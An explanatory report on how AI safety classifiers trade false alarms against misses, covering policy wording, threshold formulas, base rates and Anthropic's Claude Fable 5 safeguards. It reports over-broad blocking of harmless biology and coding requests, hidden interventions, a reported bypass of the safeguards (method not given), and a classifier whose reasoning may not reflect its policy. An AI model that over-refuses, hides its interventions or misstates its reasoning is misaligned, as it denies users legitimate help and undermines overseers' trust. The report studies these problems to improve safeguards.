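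Llama Guard's permissiveness explains only part of why its recall is lower than Llama 4's. If an operator lowered Llama Guard's threshold until it flagged 26% of the safe lookalikes, as Llama 4 does, its recall would rise from 52% to about 69%, still 24 points below Llama 4's. Llama Guard is therefore also worse at recognising what Bluesky's policy prohibits.

Among the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, Llama 4 caught 96% of those the annotators considered unsafe, compared with 61% for Llama Guard. But it also flagged roughly 70% of the 150 or so posts the annotators considered safe, while Llama Guard flagged about a quarter of them.

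Majumdar and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's weakness to its training on a fixed list of harms. Two other differences may have contributed. Llama Guard 4 is a smaller model, which Meta made by removing part of Llama 4's network. It may also have received a shorter policy. The paper's main text says it received the complete policy, but an appendix mentions only the label definitions and detailed rules, not the community guidelines.

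### Changing the policy while keeping the model

The same study varied how much of the policy each general-purpose model received. The shortest version had 242 words of label definitions. Others added 1,574 words of community guidelines, which explain the reasons for moderation, or 1,198 words of detailed rules, or both.

With the detailed rules, every model flagged fewer random posts, often about half as many, and F1 rose by up to 25%. Since few of these posts were unsafe and F1 rose, most of the flags that disappeared must have been false alarms. F1 and flagging rates don't show how many more unsafe posts the models missed.

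The community guidelines had a weaker effect even though they are longer. They reduced flagging for most models but not for Gemma 3 or Mistral, and adding them to the detailed rules made some models slightly stricter again. The content of a policy therefore seems to matter more than its length. The detailed rules include exceptions, such as for crude language about a situation instead of a person and for obviously joking threats. These exceptions probably account for much of the drop in flagging, but the rules also list violations in detail, and the study did not test the two parts separately.

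Replacing the guidelines and detailed rules with examples made some models stricter. In this version, the models received the short definitions, ten typical posts for each of Bluesky's nine labels, and ten safe posts. The table shows the change on the lookalikes, with false-alarm rates calculated as before.

| Model | Recall, full policy → examples | False alarms, full policy → examples |
|---|---|---|
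| Gemma 4 | 88% → 98% | 15% → 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86% → 95% | 18% → 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87% → 88% | 11% → 11% |

Nine tenths of the examples were violations, which may have pushed the models towards "unsafe", much as a training set with many unsafe examples would. The prompts with examples also lacked the written exceptions. There is a third possible cause for Gemma 4. To save memory, Majumdar and colleagues split the labels into three groups, asked the open models about each group separately, and flagged a post if any answer was "unsafe", which gave these models three chances to raise a false alarm.

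The choice of examples had an even larger effect. Averaged over ten models, the false-alarm rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with randomly chosen ones, and 28.7% with the ones most similar to the post under review. Llama 4 flagged 6.7% of random posts under the full policy, 23.1% with typical examples, and 49.2% with similar ones, with a false-alarm rate of about 48% in the last case. Including violations that resemble a harmless post apparently makes that post look like a violation too.

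The available comparisons of classifiers with and without written reasoning report only F1. Reasoning barely changes DynaGuard's score on new rules, which is 73.1 with it and 72.5 without. The effect is much larger for GuardReasoner, which was trained to reason about safety. Hoover and colleagues found that reasoning raised its F1 on XSTest from 78.4 to 93.5 but lowered its F1 on new rules from 51.1 to 22.0. A plausible explanation is that GuardReasoner checks for harm when it reasons, so it classifies a conversation as safe when the rule violation is harmless, such as an unauthorised discount.

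gpt-oss-safeguard has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them only on a multilingual test of general knowledge. How effort affects misses and false alarms under a policy is therefore an open question.

### How much of a position remains

The best evidence that a run-time classifier takes its strictness from the policy comes from gpt-oss-safeguard. The 20-billion-parameter model caught only 24.9% of the unsafe texts in Harsh and colleagues' collection. With OpenAI's internal policies, it reached an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation set, which means it caught at least 71% of the unsafe texts there. With a short policy on ToxicChat, its F1 was 79.9, which means it caught at least 67%. A model with a strong built-in leaning towards "safe" could not have reached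 these scores. But the texts differed as well as the policies, so the policy wording may not explain the whole gap.

A model can sometimes follow a policy without special training. In OpenAI's two tests, the general-purpose gpt-oss model of the same size scored 78.7 and 75.9, only about 4 points below the specially trained model each time.

A classifier trained on fixed categories may hardly respond to new rules. To test Llama Guard 3 on their new rules, Hoover and colleagues added an unsafe category called "Policy Violations" and explained that breaking any rule in the policy was unsafe. Its F1 was 13.1, so the violations it caught made up at most 7% of all the conversations. If half the conversations contained a violation, it caught at most one in seven. A general-purpose Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 60.7. WildGuard scored 20.9, but that result is less informative because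 its standard template has no place for a policy.

Classifiers that accept a policy at run time don't necessarily apply it neutrally either. In the Bluesky study, Shieldstral flagged a third of the safe random posts, while the general-purpose Mistral model flagged 8% under the same policy. Much of this may be due to how the researchers ran Shieldstral. They asked it ten separate questions about each post, one per category, and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5. If each question had a 4% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, about a third of safe posts would be flagged.

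Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 received the complete policy in the same format and usually chose the same label. On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, their agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when two judges always agree. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 the exceptions. Gemma 4 labelled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat because the policy prohibits promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 passed it because the policy allows provocative political opinion.

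Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, and agreement between them was low (kappa = 0.27). A more detailed policy could settle some of these cases, but in the others the policy permits either decision, and each model follows its own tendency.

An operator can't always detect such a leaning by reading the model's explanation. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy it received. A provider's rules can also override the operator's. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini examples of past decisions, Google's filters blocked 11.4% of the requests about posts that Bluesky had labelled, before the model could apply Bluesky's policy.

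Policies that contradict ordinary safety rules directly test whether a classifier has a built-in leaning. Hoover and colleagues included two kinds in their test set. In "Ultra Safety" cases, the policy prohibits language that the usual harm categories permit, so a classifier that relies on those categories will miss violations. In "Anti Safety" cases, the policy permits something that classifiers often flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting, so the same classifier will raise false alarms.

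## How operators choose between false alarms and misses

However an operator adjusts a classifier, it will block some safe requests and pass some harmful ones. The best balance depends on how much harm each type of error does and how often harmful requests occur. Few developers explain how they weigh the two errors. Anthropic has done so for its model Claude Fable 5, which it released with classifiers it knew would block many harmless questions.

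### The threshold that costs least

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a request a probability p of being harmful. Flagging the request is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Passing the request has an expected cost of p × C_M, where C_M is the cost of a miss. Flagging costs no more than passing when

(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_M

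which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

The right-hand side is the threshold that minimises expected loss. It depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and if a miss is nine times as bad, it is 0.1. The formula assumes that correct decisions incur no loss and that p is a true probability, which the raw scores of most classifiers are not.

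If the operator of a homework helper for children considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should block any request with more than a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of being harmful. The operator of a fiction-writing tool for adults might consider it twice as bad to block a legitimate scene as to pass one that breaks the rules, which gives a threshold of 2/3, or about 67%. The homework helper should therefore block a request for a murder scene that has a 10% chance of being harmful, while the fiction tool should allow it.

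These ratios are invented, and a real product would need several. A child who asks whether an adult's behaviour counts as abuse may lose a chance of help if the system blocks the question. If that false alarm is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, the threshold rises to 10/60, or 17%. In the fiction tool, missing working bomb instructions inside a story might be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%. An operator can set thresholds by subject if the classifier scores each subject separately, as OpenAI's moderation model does for 13 categories.

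Artificial Analysis gives similar advice without a formula. It recommends permissive classifiers for social platforms and creative tools, where a few misses are tolerable, and strict ones for child safety and clinical tools, where a single miss can be unacceptable.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes when harmful requests are more or less common and the classifier's error rates stay the same.

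| Harmful requests | Correct flags |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

A balanced test set has the mix in the first row, so the classifier looks nearly perfect. Testing on a balanced set also understates how much reducing false alarms improves precision. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 98.9% to 99.9% on the balanced set. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same cut raises precision from 8% to 47%, while raising recall from 90% to 99% brings it only to 9%.

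Small test sets can't measure very low false-alarm rates. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and a classifier that flags none of them could still wrongly flag up to about 1.2% of similar safe prompts, at 95% confidence.

A classifier can be worth running even if only 8% of its flags are correct. In the example, it prevents 90 misses but causes 999 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easily true for the homework helper but not for the fiction tool, whose operator would do better with no classifier than with this one at this setting.

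An operator also has to adjust the raw threshold for the base rate if the classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a request that scores 0.95 is only about 2% likely to be harmful, and one that scores 0.9995 is about 67% likely. If the homework helper's operator set the raw threshold at 0.02, the system would block far too much, even by the operator's own cautious standard.

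### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of the company's free moderation model, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It does not give thresholds, recall or false-alarm rates, so developers have to measure the model's error rates on their own traffic. The area also depends on how common a category is in the test set, because random scoring would produce an area equal to the category's share of the items. A low figure can therefore mean that the model recognises a category poorly or that the category is rare in the test.

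Slack lets administrators choose between three filter settings for its AI features. "Default" covers prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. "Maximum" also covers the profiling of individual employees, and "None" removes these filters but leaves other protections in place. The settings differ in the subjects they cover, so switching to "Maximum" may not change how Slack treats a borderline violent message. Slack suggests that administrators might change the setting to stop the filters from blocking legitimate policy questions or searches for security information.

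Anthropic's constitutional classifiers guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples that language models generate from a constitution, a written list of prohibited and permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype designed primarily for robustness, which refused substantially more requests than later versions. An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, equivalent to 19 more refusals.

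*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. The first has the same design as the 2025 version, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The others judge each answer together with its prompt.

| System | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% |
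| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe as the first stage | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. But the older design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison, so something other than the new design must explain most of the drop. Different thresholds may be part of the explanation. For the first two systems, they set thresholds that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The traffic and training data also differed from those of 2025.

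The percentages in the table include correct refusals, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of requests to the production version, or one in 2,000. Even when the average over all traffic is this low, a few users may be wrongly refused often. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on MMLU-Chemistry, which has school and college questions, and 26.05% on GPQA-Chemistry, which has graduate-level questions. Such a classifier would often block a research chemist's legitimate questions, even though few ordinary users would notice it.

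### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Its earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, while Fable 5's classifiers redirected most requests about biology and chemistry to the less capable model.

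The 5% is a share of sessions, which contain many requests, so it is not directly comparable with the constitutional classifiers' 0.05% of requests. If a session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would contain at least one flag. At that rate, Fable 5's classifiers would still have flagged requests about five times as often as the earlier production version.

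Anthropic explained why it accepted false alarms from Fable 5's biology classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. People who used Fable 5 only for programming gained from the earlier release, and biologists lost little compared with a delay, during which they would not have had the model either. This argument becomes weaker with time, as a better classifier becomes possible.

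The formula for the best threshold also helps explain why Anthropic blocked almost a whole subject. If a miss could do a thousand to a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold is between 0.1% and 0.0001%. No classifier described here estimates probabilities that accurately, and blocking almost the whole subject avoids the need to. Handing a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it also makes a false alarm less harmful, which lowers the best threshold further. The handoff helps a user with a simple health question more than a researcher who needs the stronger model.

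Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block on purpose. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a further post on the cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifier should always block.
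- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, which it should also block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, many of which it should allow, although it blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, where Anthropic considers any block likely to be a false alarm.

A security professional with permission to test a client's network would probably call a block on that work a false alarm, but the block is correct under Anthropic's policy. Published reductions in false alarms therefore depend on who defines a false alarm.

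Users began complaining soon after Fable 5 launched. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that it flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to the press report *It blocked us at 'hello'*. Users also filed bug reports about blocks on harmless messages and on edits to a security architect's résumé. These complaints can't show how often the safeguards block harmless requests, but Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards overly broad.

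At first, Anthropic also hid the interventions that limited work on rival language models. After researchers objected, it apologised and said it would make them visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers (Fortune, 2026). Hidden interventions also make errors harder to measure, because users can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

The cybersecurity classifier became stricter before it became more permissive. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls after learning of a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. It said the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

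In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to another model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. If the new classifier misses little of what it should catch, at most about 15% of the earlier biology flags were correct under the revised policy.

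Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a similar change for cybersecurity on 1 September. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The post's introduction calls this 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had previously blocked some of those requests on purpose, so not all of the interventions it removed were false positives under the old policy.

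Neither announcement gives miss rates from before and after the change. Anthropic says the biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, and that it found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. This is some evidence that recall did not fall sharply. But a higher threshold alone could have cut interventions by 60% or 85%, so the figures do not show how much of the reduction came from better recognition.

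OpenAI also often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about real use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Starting strict makes sense when an operator is unsure how much harm a miss would cause. But users complain about false alarms, while misses may go unnoticed, so an operator who responds mainly to complaints will tend to become more permissive than the harm from each kind of error justifies.

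### Whether recall should come first

A single miss is often worse than a single false alarm, and Harsh and colleagues assume this when they rank classifiers by recall. But most traffic contains far more harmless requests that could be wrongly flagged than harmful requests that could be missed.

In their tests, switching the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from loose to strict mode raises recall by 37 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 39. In their collection, where more than half the texts are unsafe, strict mode catches about 16,100 more unsafe texts and raises about 14,000 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is at least 0.9 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, the same rates would give 37 more catches and about 39,000 more false alarms, and a miss would have to be over 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify strict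 mode. That threshold would probably be lower in practice, because many of the safe texts in the collection are borderline, but the case for loose mode would still be far stronger in ordinary traffic than in the collection.

False alarms can also make a product less safe. If reviewers check every flag and only 8% are correct, they read more than 11 harmless requests for each harmful one and may start to dismiss flags too quickly. Users may move to a service with weaker safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

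Operators have the strongest reason to favor recall when a single miss could cause irreversible harm and a blocked user can easily get help elsewhere. Even then, recall can't be the only criterion. It is more useful for operators to first fix the false-alarm rate they can accept on realistic traffic, then look for the classifier with the highest recall at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues did something close to this when they set their classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat before comparing how well each resisted attack.

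### A second check on flagged items

An operator can avoid part of the trade-off by sending flagged requests to another classifier instead of blocking them. The first classifier can be very strict, because its false alarms add only some computing time and a short delay. Suppose the fiction tool's operator considers a second check 1% as bad as a miss, and the check makes no errors. The operator should then forward any request that is at least 1% likely to be harmful, although it would block a request outright only at 67%.

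In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A strict first classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 95 harmful requests and 4,995 safe ones, which then go to a second classifier. If the second classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and flags 1% of the safe ones, the system blocks about 90 harmful requests and 50 safe ones. Recall is about 90%, as with the single classifier, but false alarms fall from 999 to 50 and precision rises from 8% to 64%. The second classifier runs on about 5% of the traffic, so the operator can use a larger model for it.

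A 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic for the second classifier, because the safe requests that reach it already looked harmful to the first. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would raise about 500 false alarms and precision would be only 15%. A second check helps most when it uses information that the first one lacked.

Anthropic's production system works similarly. A probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to make the final decision. It refuses 0.05% of traffic. If the probe had blocked every exchange it flagged, refusals would have been about 110 times as common.

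The second classifier checks only the requests that the first one flags, so it cannot catch the harmful requests that the first one misses, which in the example are five of the 100. The operator therefore has to set the first classifier's threshold mainly for recall and rely on the second to limit false alarms.
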